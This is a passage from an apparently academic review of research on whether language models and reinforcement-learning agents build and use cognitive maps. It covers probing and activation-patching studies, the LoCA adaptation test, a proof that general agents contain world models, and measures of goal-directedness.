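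The contrast between the models is weaker evidence. The foraging model only had to close a loop, while the other two had to write a shortest path, which requires knowing the connections among many squares. They might need the direction words for longer because their task was harder. Setting states to zero is also crude. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can take a model far from its usual activity. The hybrid's walks had up to 50 moves, so the erasure may have disrupted it more than the foraging model, whose loops had at most 12. Replacing each state with its average over many walks would disrupt the models less.

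Choices alone would have shown the shortest-path model's weakness, since it failed whenever the walk in its context had an unfamiliar length. But they would not have shown that the hybrid model used a procedure other than a map, because it found correct paths between new pairs of squares in grids it had never seen. Its failures on larger grids would not have shown this either, because a model with an accurate map could also fail there. A path from one edge of a 5-by-5 grid to the other can require four moves in the same direction, and no shortest path in training did.

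The foraging model's accuracy was 100 percent after two or three steps, fell to 71 percent at around 11 steps, and then recovered. At first the model slightly favored going straight back, which Baumgartner and colleagues interpret as a simple rule that it later replaces with a map. But when little of the grid is known, going back is the only move certain to be legal, so a perfect predictor would favor it too. The model also never had a destination, so its map does not show that it can plan.

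### The pull of a useless key

The other studies used models trained on ordinary text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text, including the walls, its position and the goal, and chose one of four moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

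On the smallest grids, 97 percent of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79 percent on the largest. Its accuracy was 100 percent on grids without obstacles and 67 percent on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seems to respond to a grid's layout rather than to incidental features of its presentation.

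In another task, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75 percent went toward the key. In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with the key 67 percent of the time.

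Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games and stories in its training data. The prompt is a simpler explanation. Even for grids without a door, it included a long description of how keys work, with an emphatic reminder that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The 67 percent is also hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it. If the model already preferred that side of the grid, the key may have had little effect. Picking up a key on an equally short path doesn't make the route longer anyway, so the detours in the grid without a door are better evidence that the key distracted the model.

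### A blurred map next to an exact one

Arghal and colleagues looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B by probing its hidden states from just before it began its written reasoning. The probe received these states and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was there. A small neural network probe got about 70 percent of the squares right, and up to 75.7 percent for 11-by-11 grids. It often marked several neighboring squares as the goal or the agent, but its best guess for each was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It located walls less accurately.

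A linear probe reached only 39 percent on the 11-by-11 grids, from which the researchers infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But this probe could only add the contributions of the hidden state and the coordinates, so it could hardly place the goal on a different square in each grid. Its low score therefore reflects this limitation more than how the model encodes the map.

Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

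That is possible, but other results are evidence against it. Averaged over grid sizes in the same way, about 87 percent of moves were optimal on the real grid, so the moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 percent of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered, which isn't surprising because the exact grid was still in its context.

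The 57.9 percent figure also lacks a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move can easily look right on a map that is slightly off. In a maze, usually only one move is right. Accordingly, the decoded map seemed to explain 88 percent of mistakes in grids with few walls and 37 percent in the most maze-like ones. The researchers could find out how much of this is coincidence by blurring the real grid at random by the same amount and repeating the comparison.

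Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time from states recorded after the written reasoning and 41.5 percent from states recorded before it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. From the states before reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would get 0.1 percent, but guessing the same move five times would also do better than that, because paths often continue in a straight line. These results are weak evidence of a plan several moves long. The probe could have missed such a plan, though, since it got a third of the next moves wrong even when the model had finished reasoning and was about to answer.

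The intervention was less successful than the decoding. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a 7-by-7 grid so that the correct move changed, then copied hidden states from one version into the model's run on the other. Copying states at a single layer never changed the model's chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once changed it, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing every state for the grid is much like showing the model a different grid, so this reveals little about how the model finds a route.

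The map probe read from neither of those places, so although it found a rough map, nobody has shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves. The researchers describe the causal link as an open challenge.

Unlike Tolman's mazes, the task also did not require the model to remember a map. When Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked unnecessarily, ran into walls and walked toward known dead ends. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked and headed for dead ends. The researchers dropped this version of the task, though it would have been the better test of a cognitive map.

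### Maps that go unused

Other studies have the model build a map from a walk. *ICLR* (2025) gave language models long random walks through a hidden network whose places were labeled with ordinary, unrelated words. After enough steps, the arrangement of the hidden states for the words resembled the network. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) extended this by mixing walks through a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. The model kept the two structures in separate directions of its activity, whereas simply counting which word follows which should have produced a blend.

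In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three of Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, another open model, could use such a map. The models could reliably continue a walk, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though the map in their hidden states was just as clear.

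In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was around 40 percent. Some of the models scored above 75 percent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so understanding the rule was not the main problem. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the hidden network was a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

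Lepori and colleagues call such maps "inert", meaning that they can be decoded but don't help the model respond. They infer this mainly from the models' failures, without editing the maps. The failures are still a good reason not to conclude that a model has a usable map just because a picture of its activity resembles a grid.

### Putting Eve in Beth's place

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which tested 11 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The tests covered 14 kinds of relationship, including family ties, age, compass directions and genes that activate or repress one another. Each prompt stated two relationships and asked about a third that followed from them. For example, a prompt might say that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then ask whether Alice is Carol's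 grandmother. The models had to answer in one word, without written reasoning. In most settings, models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

Correct answers don't show how a model stores the family. It could attach a label to Beth that identifies her as Alice's daughter. Or it could set up three places in a family tree, for a grandmother, a mother and a daughter, and separately record who occupies each. Both methods give the same answers, so we can't tell which one a model uses by asking it ordinary questions.

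Qin and colleagues used what they call a mosaic experiment to test whether the model's hidden states for a person contain a label such as "daughter of Daisy" or only the person's name and place in the family tree. They ran a second prompt in which Daisy has a daughter Eve, and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They recorded the hidden states at every layer for the first mention of "Eve", substituted them for those of the first mention of "Beth" in the original prompt, and asked the model about Eve. The model should name Daisy as Eve's mother if the states contain the label, but should put Eve in Beth's position if they contain only her name and place.

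The model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol as Eve's daughter, and it still identified Alice as Carol's grandmother. When asked for the name of Alice's daughter, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve, which makes sense because the second mention of Beth was still in the prompt. Exchanging the position information for Alice and Beth barely changed the answers, which ruled out a simpler explanation based on word order.

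A further experiment suggests that the model combines name and place by addition. For a name $n$ in a place $p$, the hidden state is roughly

$$a(n,p)\approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{place}}(p)$$

If this is right, subtracting Daisy's state as the grandmother from her state as the granddaughter cancels the name and leaves only the difference between the two places. Qin and colleagues added this difference to Alice's state and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. This worked in most settings, with some exceptions among comparisons of order.

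The edits' effect on the model's answers is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, which can pick up information that the model doesn't use. The edits also produced specific new answers instead of general failure.

### Links instead of coordinates

A model could represent a family tree or a maze in at least two ways. It could give every person or place a position in a coordinate system and read distant relationships directly from those positions. Or it could store only the individual links and combine them when a question requires it.

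Qin and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states for a person contain that person's position in the whole family or only the link to one relative. In the original prompt, Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The second prompt changes only the first link, making Beth Alice's mother and Carol Alice's sister. They took the hidden states from the second half of this prompt, which describes Beth and Carol, and put them into the original one. The model's answer should change to "sister" if Carol's states contain her position in the whole family, and stay "granddaughter" if they contain only her link to Beth.

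In most cases, the model answered that she was the granddaughter. It had evidently stored the two links separately and combined them when asked.

This experiment closely resembles transition revaluation, with the change made inside the model. The model processed Carol's part of the story with one first link in place, then had to answer with a different one. A successor learner would fail this kind of test, but the models in this study mostly passed, as a model-based learner would.

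The models were not entirely consistent. When Qin and colleagues reversed the roles of the two prompts, some answers followed the family that the transplanted states came from. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes did this in the original arrangement too. In one reversed case, the model had trouble with the direct link between Beth and Carol, which was the same in both prompts. This suggests that the states sometimes also contain a position in the whole family. The researchers do not know what determines which kind of information a model uses.

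The representation Qin and colleagues found is more like a list of direct train connections than a map that gives every place a position. Such a list still counts as a cognitive map, since a traveler can work out longer journeys from it. But because it lacks coordinates, longer chains should take more work and allow more mistakes, as they did for GPT-4 in CogEval, and a model may know every link on a route without being able to find the route in a single step.

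The distinction also raises a doubt about Baumgartner and colleagues' conclusions. They looked for a map made of coordinates and took the shortest-path and hybrid models' continued reliance on the direction words as a sign that they lacked one. But a model would also keep relying on those words if it stored each link with the words describing it and used those links while writing a route. The hybrid model may therefore have a map made of links. Moving a single link from one walk into another, as Qin and colleagues did with families, would test this.

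Even the stored links are less unified than a printed map. A transformer retrieves earlier information using pairs of "keys", which determine what a later token retrieves, and "values", which hold that information. Qin and colleagues found that about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 percent of the total, were enough to connect names with places in the family tree. When they edited a few of the values for Alice, the model named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. No single family tree fits both answers, so the model must retrieve the relationship differently depending on the direction of the question, even though it normally answers correctly in both directions.

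These keys and values were sufficient for correct answers but not necessary. At some stages of the search for them, the rest of the model's memory could also support correct answers on its own, so the model has backup copies of the information. This may explain why some edits did not have the expected effect. The method also reveals little when a model can't do the task, because the researchers rely on its answers to see what an edit did.

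Grant and colleagues' warning about unnatural activity also applies here. Eve's states are natural on their own, but no ordinary prompt would place them between Alice and Carol. Still, a dormant pathway is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern of answers about Eve across so many models and kinds of relationship.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments involve only three names and two links, and the model never has to choose an action. To work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, the model must combine links, but it does not have to compare routes or pursue a reward. The study therefore provides good evidence that the model has a map and can combine its parts, but it does not show model-based control.

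The same method could test whether a model combines links when it chooses a room. Researchers could run the six-room story twice, once with the original doors and once with the doors of rooms 3 and 4 swapped, and copy only the hidden states for those two doors from the second prompt into the first. If the model combines links, it should then switch its choice in the lobby from room 2 to room 1.

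## What behavior can and cannot establish

Editing hidden states requires access to a model's weights, and the companies behind the strongest models keep those private, so outside researchers must rely mostly on behavior to find out whether these models plan. What a test result can show depends on where the model learned the map, what changed at the test, and what else could have produced the same choices.

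### The tests side by side

In the table, a pass means that the model's choices fit the new situation, as a planner's would.

| Test | Where the learning sits | What changes at the test | What else could produce a pass | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route and revaluation questions in a prompt | Context | Doors or rewards, by description | Guessing between two rooms, or switching after any change | The model can combine facts that it can still read | The model misread the map, searched it badly or had none |
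| Forced detours in Manhattan | Weights | The taxi's position, with every street still open | A sense of direction and knowledge of the legal turns | The model can track its position off the usual routes | The model has a poor map, or has lost its place on a good one |
| Two-step task | Context | The rewards, a little in every round | Taking the ship named after the last planet with treasure | Choices depend on the reward and on how the player reached it | Random or repetitive play, or a wrong idea of how the ships work |
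| Reversals, codebooks and unused objects | Weights | The question or the destination | Associations between words, or lucky wandering | The model can use stored facts for a new purpose | The model can't use in one step what it has stored |
| Reward after unrewarded training | Weights | Rewards begin | Shorter or better formatted answers | Training changed how the model answers | Very little |
| New task after fine-tuning | Weights, with the new task in the context | The instructions | Close attention to the prompt | Instructions can override trained responses | Habit, or careless reading |
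| Outcome devaluation, as proposed | Weights | The worth of an outcome | Obeying an announcement | The model knows what its action earns | Habit, or a new fact that the model applies only in other contexts |

Most of the failures have at least two explanations. In the reversal and codebook tests, the controls rule out every explanation except that the model failed to use a stored fact for a new purpose.

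None of these tests involves closing a street and having a general language model find a detour using a map stored in its weights, which would be the closest equivalent of Tolman and Honzik's barrier. An experimenter could tell a model that a particular bridge is closed and ask for another route across the river, without supplying a map. The bridge should be obscure, because people have written a lot about detours around famous ones.

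### Agents that have a model and still fail

The strongest evidence that a failure does not show the absence of a model comes from agents built with a learned model. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn to predict the results of their actions and use these predictions to choose actions or to improve their choices. *The LoCA (Local Change Adaptation) Regret*, by Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), presents a test of whether such agents adapt the way a planner should.

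The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, and the agent learns from starting points all over the environment. In the second phase, T1 gives only 1, and the agent always starts in a small zone around T1 that it can leave only through that exit. So it learns about the new reward without revisiting the rest of the environment, like the learner the experimenter puts directly into room 3 of the six rooms. In the third phase, the agent can start elsewhere again, and a good planner should head for T2 at once.

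Although the change is local, it reverses the best choice almost everywhere. One version used a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. Since $0.97^{23}$ is just under one half, 23 extra steps reduce a reward's value by about half. The change therefore switched the better exit from T1 to T2, except in squares at least 23 steps closer to one exit than to the other, where the nearer exit was better both before and after.

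Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their score, the LoCA regret, adds up how often the agent misses T2 during third-phase training. An agent that adapts perfectly scores 0, and 1,000 points correspond to 1,000 training steps of complete failure. The best version of MuZero scored 2,240, and the other five scored between 2,460 and 6,120. All six adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that scored 7,300, but fell well short of perfect adaptation. PlaNet could not learn the task, so the researchers could not test how it adapted.

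Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. At intervals during the second phase, they froze learning, started the agent from points all over the environment, and checked whether it came close to the best possible reward. Neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2 adapted in the second phase of a task that required steering a two-jointed arm to one of two targets using only camera images.

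For DreamerV2, the researchers could see why by plotting the rewards its model predicted. The agent trains its model on a large memory of past experience. When it kept the whole memory, thousands of old entries still recorded the high reward at T1, so the model continued to overestimate it. When the researchers emptied the memory between phases, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rest of the environment. In both cases, the agent had a model, but important parts of it were wrong.

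Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better when each new experience replaced the oldest memory from the same neighborhood and memories of other places stayed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that the unmodified agents failed again in a later comparison. The agents had a learned model either way, and whether they passed depended on how they managed their memories.

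An agent can also fail even when its model is accurate. Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that stored their models as tables. All three did equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. One of the other two recalculated only the value of its current square, so the values of distant squares never changed while it was stuck near T1. The other predicted where it would be in two steps if it behaved as usual, so its predictions depended on its old route to T1. Both earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting the 1 point there while they mostly moved back and forth.

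The failures show that these agents lacked flexible model-based control in the changed environment, but the agents may still have had a model. Garrett and colleagues' simulated planner kept pressing for spoiled pellets even though it planned every choice. A language model could fail in the same way if researchers fine-tune it on a change. Too little fine-tuning may leave it relying on the old facts, and too much may damage everything it has to combine with the new facts.

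Passing LoCA is fairly good evidence of an internal world model, though slightly weaker than Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues suggest when they call adaptation impossible without one. A basic successor learner would fail because it has learned to predict almost no visits to T2, so it underestimates the value of going there. But a Q-learner that replays its stored steps could pass without predicting where its actions lead. The stored steps would then serve as a model, and whether to call them one is partly a matter of definition.

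### Answers that were already in the training text

Unlike rats, language models may also pass these tests by continuing a familiar kind of text, because their training data includes psychology textbooks, descriptions of experiments and accounts of how people behave. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation and propose two checks for it.

As one check, the experimenters can give the test material to at least two language models from other developers and ask them, using several wordings, to predict how a person and a model would respond. They decide in advance how close a prediction must be to count as a match. If the predictions match the result, the experimenters can't distinguish a psychological process the model shares with people from text continuation. A match doesn't show that the model lacks the process, since a model that had it would give the same answers.

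Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader. All three said they did not know the study.

A forecast works only if the forecasting model can read what the tested model read. If the tested model instead learned through changes to its weights, experimenters can compare it with a copy from before the training, whose context contains the training examples or a description of the training. If the copy behaves like the trained model, this information was enough to produce the effect. If it doesn't, the training did something that the information in context could not, provided that the copy has shown on a separate task that it can use such information.

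Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one. They found that none of the studies of machines trained on text had used either check to exclude this explanation. In twelve of the 43 studies, a description, an instruction or some other change to the text was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Three language-model studies were less open to this explanation because they used the same text in every condition. A language model coded the studies, and a second model from another developer agreed with the main classification of 41 of them.

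The audit did not cover cognitive maps, and its lesson applies to some tests of them better than others. It doesn't apply to the taxi models or the small transformers that learned codebooks, because their training contained no text about psychology. It also gives little reason to doubt correct answers to new problems. A forecasting model would predict room 1 after the reward changes in the six rooms, but so would anyone who can solve the problem. Generating the layout and rewards at random is a better safeguard for such questions, because no existing text then contains the answer.

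The extrapolation explanation matters most when the evidence is a humanlike mistake. If a model trained at length to earn green coins keeps earning them after they become worthless, it may have formed a habit or be acting out the standard finding about overtrained rats. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that forecasts might predict this pattern. A told copy would help distinguish these explanations. If it stopped earning green coins after reading the whole record of the coin training, while the trained model continued, something other than the description would have to explain the trained model's persistence.

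When a test measures an ability, however, a model's success counts even if another copy can succeed when given the relevant facts in its prompt. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, models did well with the facts in their prompts and badly without them. If a trained model could find from memory an object that was never a goal in training, that would be just as much of an achievement even if another copy could do it with the map in its prompt.

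### A proof that competence requires a model

The best argument for behavioral evidence is a mathematical proof by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent is reliable enough at enough multi-step goals, an observer can use the agent's choices to work out how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent or knowing how it learned.

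The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent always knows which state it is in and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals can be sequences, such as reaching one place and then another, or alternatives, such as completing either of two sequences. A goal's depth is the largest number of subgoals in any of its sequences. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

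An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a spaceship reaches planet X 70 percent of the time, and we offer the agent two bets on the next ten flights. It can try for at most six landings on X, or for seven or more. The first bet succeeds 35 percent of the time and the second 65 percent, so a good agent takes the second. If we raise the threshold by one, "at most seven" succeeds 62 percent of the time and "eight or more" 38 percent, so the agent should switch. In the proof, the two bets start with different actions, so the agent's first action reveals its choice.

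If an agent that always takes the better bet switches at this point, the probability must be between about 65 and 74 percent. More flights narrow the range. An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but only when the two bets are nearly equal. In this example, picking the worse bet at the second line would give the agent only 62 percent of the best possible chance, so an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.3 could not make that mistake.

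Let $P$ be the true probability of an outcome and $\hat P$ the estimate taken from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues show that

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For our spaceship, $P$ is 0.7. If the agent handles goals with a depth of 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.42/90}\approx 0.07$, so the estimate lies between 0.63 and 0.77. At a depth of 11, the error can reach 0.22, and at a depth of 2 it can reach 0.68, which rules out very little. Halving the bound takes goals about four times as deep. The bound can be tight even for an agent that usually fails, if its goals are deep enough. With a $\delta$ of 0.9 and a depth of 1,001, it is 0.06.

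The theorem does not apply to agents with one-step goals. Suppose an agent only has to reach a given planet on its next flight. It needs to know which ship is more likely to get there, but it makes the same choices whether the odds are 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot derive a useful bound on any of the probabilities from the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind.

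The two-step task has nearly the same weakness, despite its second step. Let $p_X$ and $p_Y$ be the chances that ship X and ship Y reach planet X, and let $V_X$ and $V_Y$ be the values of the two planets. The difference in value between the ships is

$$(p_X-p_Y)\,(V_X-V_Y)$$

To pick the better ship, a player needs to know only which ship goes to planet X more often and which planet is currently better. Someone could play perfectly without knowing whether ships go astray 30 percent of the time or 3 percent. If experimenters added bets on the number of landings, the task would also show whether a language model has learned these odds from its list of flights.

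### How far the proof reaches

Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions. A language model working in the world can't observe everything relevant to its task, and it often gives different answers to the same question. Nobody has measured its $\delta$ over a full set of goals. Richens and colleagues tested weaker conditions in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

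Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that requiring reliability across all goals is the wrong starting point. They prove that if an agent is less than perfect and chooses from its current state and goal alone, then for any $\delta$ below 1, its shortfall will exceed $\delta$ on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that loses 1 percent of its remaining chance of success each time it repeats a maneuver has lost more than half after 69 repetitions, since $0.99^{69}\approx 0.4998$.

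This limits the original theorem less than it may seem to. Richens and colleagues need reliability only up to a fixed depth, and their proof uses only a small set of $n$ goals. A language model also chooses from its whole context, so the impossibility result may not cover it. But Lu and colleagues are right that an agent can know one part of its environment well and another badly. They instead test the agent on goals that depend on a single step, such as one ship's flight to one planet. If it is reliable on those goals and $\delta$ is below one half, the error for that step is at most

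$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P$ at 0.7, $\delta$ at 0.1 and $n$ at 100, the new bound is 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the earlier one. But its second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the new bound can't fall below 0.026 in this example, and at a depth of 1,000 the earlier bound is tighter. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so we can use it to confirm that an agent knows a step we already understand, but not to discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

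For language models, certifying individual steps seems more realistic than reaching a general verdict. A researcher could establish that a model can predict what happens at a particular junction, or after a particular computer command, without deciding whether it represents the whole city or machine.

### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference version is instead titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is more precise than "need". Anyone who knows the agent's responses to enough goals can calculate the world model's probabilities from them, though the agent itself may never do so.

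An agent that follows a huge table listing the right action for every goal in every situation meets the conditions of the theorem, and an observer could recover the environment from the table. But the agent isn't using model-based control, because the planning happened when somebody filled in the table and the agent doesn't work out consequences when it chooses an action.

This gap differs from the one Lepori and colleagues found, where researchers could decode a map from a model's activity but the model couldn't use it. A map recovered from an agent's choices can't go unused in that way, because the choices themselves contain the information, but it could still be scattered across millions of stored responses.

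The strongest argument against the idea that a model has memorized its routes in a lookup table is that the table soon becomes too large for any real system. The taxi study's map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, which give about 21 million pairs of starting points and destinations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters might conceivably store a first turn for each pair. But if any one of the 9,846 street segments may be closed, there are about 200 billion combinations of route and closure, and if any two may be closed, there are about $10^{15}$. A model that found good routes in a random sample of these cases could not have stored them all, so it would have to work out at least part of each answer when asked.

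I find this argument convincing, but it rules out only stored answers. A short rule can also cover a vast number of cases, as the taxi model's internal compass did on random detours. So an experimenter would have to choose street closures that make following a compass lead the wrong way, for example by turning the direct approach to the destination into a dead end. If a model passed that test across a large random sample, I would accept from its behavior alone that it uses a model of the streets to choose its route. We still could not tell from its behavior whether it keeps a map with coordinates or a list of links.

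### Abilities that a model has but doesn't use

A model can also fail a planning test because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this separately from the abilities themselves. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{R-R_0}{R^{*}-R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average performance on a task, $R_0$ is the performance of random choices, and $R^{*}$ is what the model could achieve if it fully used the abilities it has. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance.

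One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with some random error each time. With five blocks to choose from, a random tower averages 15 centimeters and the best one 17.5. Suppose a model can measure well enough to build the best tower but averages only 16.5 centimeters. It gains 1.5 of the 2.5 centimeters it could gain over a random tower, so its goal-directedness is $1.5/2.5=0.6$. A model that measures too poorly to average more than 16.5 centimeters would score 1 for the same towers.

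To estimate $R^{*}$, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated what a model with those skills could achieve. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but didn't. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could follow a given building plan almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan.

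Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to make a real effort helped, but it still performed well below what its skills allowed. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. However, the measure assumes that a short task brings out a model's full ability. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, in which case a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal. The experiments left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's replies, so these scores provide little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

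Everitt and colleagues' measure can't be used to determine whether a model plans, because an agent that follows a stored habit perfectly could score high and a planner that gives up early could score low. It does offer a common-sense explanation for some failures, which is that a model may have an ability and not use it. GPT-4 could tell real connections from invented ones in CogEval's graphs but did not reliably check its own routes, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro could have measured its blocks again. Before concluding that a model lacks a map, experimenters should test each part of the task separately and use those results to predict how well the model should do on the full task.

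### One label or a profile

Some of the confusion may come from assuming that a system must be either model-based or model-free. Van Seijen and colleagues note that methods can vary in so many ways that a two-way label stops being useful, and that very different internal processes can produce similar behavior. The alternative is to measure separately how much a system's choices change when a reward changes, when a connection changes, when the route gets longer, or when the same facts are in the weights instead of the prompt.

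The successor representation is one reason to prefer a profile, because it passes some classic tests for planning and fails others. Carvalho and colleagues describe a learner that fits the two labels even less well. It records which of its predictions tend to go together. In the six rooms, its prediction for room 1 would be tied to its prediction for room 3. When it finds that room 3 now leads somewhere else, it immediately adjusts its prediction for room 1 without returning to room 1, replaying a memory or looking ahead. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people partly succeed after connections change, which Momennejad and colleagues had attributed to planning. A network that behaves like a planner after purely model-free training is also hard to label.

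The best reply is that a profile describes behavior without explaining it. To predict how a system will respond to a kind of change that nobody has tested, we need a theory of how it chooses, not just a list of its sensitivities. Experimenters thought of policy revaluation only because they had worked out what a successor learner would do. The LoCA research also moved in the opposite direction when Wan and colleagues, who included van Seijen, replaced its original graded score with a simple verdict of adaptive or not. They did this because the speed of relearning in the third phase also depends on things unrelated to planning, such as how well the agent explores.

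I think the reply is right about explanation, but it doesn't justify giving a language model a single label. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Rodríguez Salgado's main set of mazes with reasoning switched on and few with it switched off. "Model-based" is a reasonable description of how it solved them with reasoning on, but a poor guide to what it will do with reasoning off. The label is more useful when it is limited to a particular setting and a particular source for the map. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model after a road closes needs to know whether it learned the roads from its prompt or from its training, and whether it can write out its reasoning before it answers.
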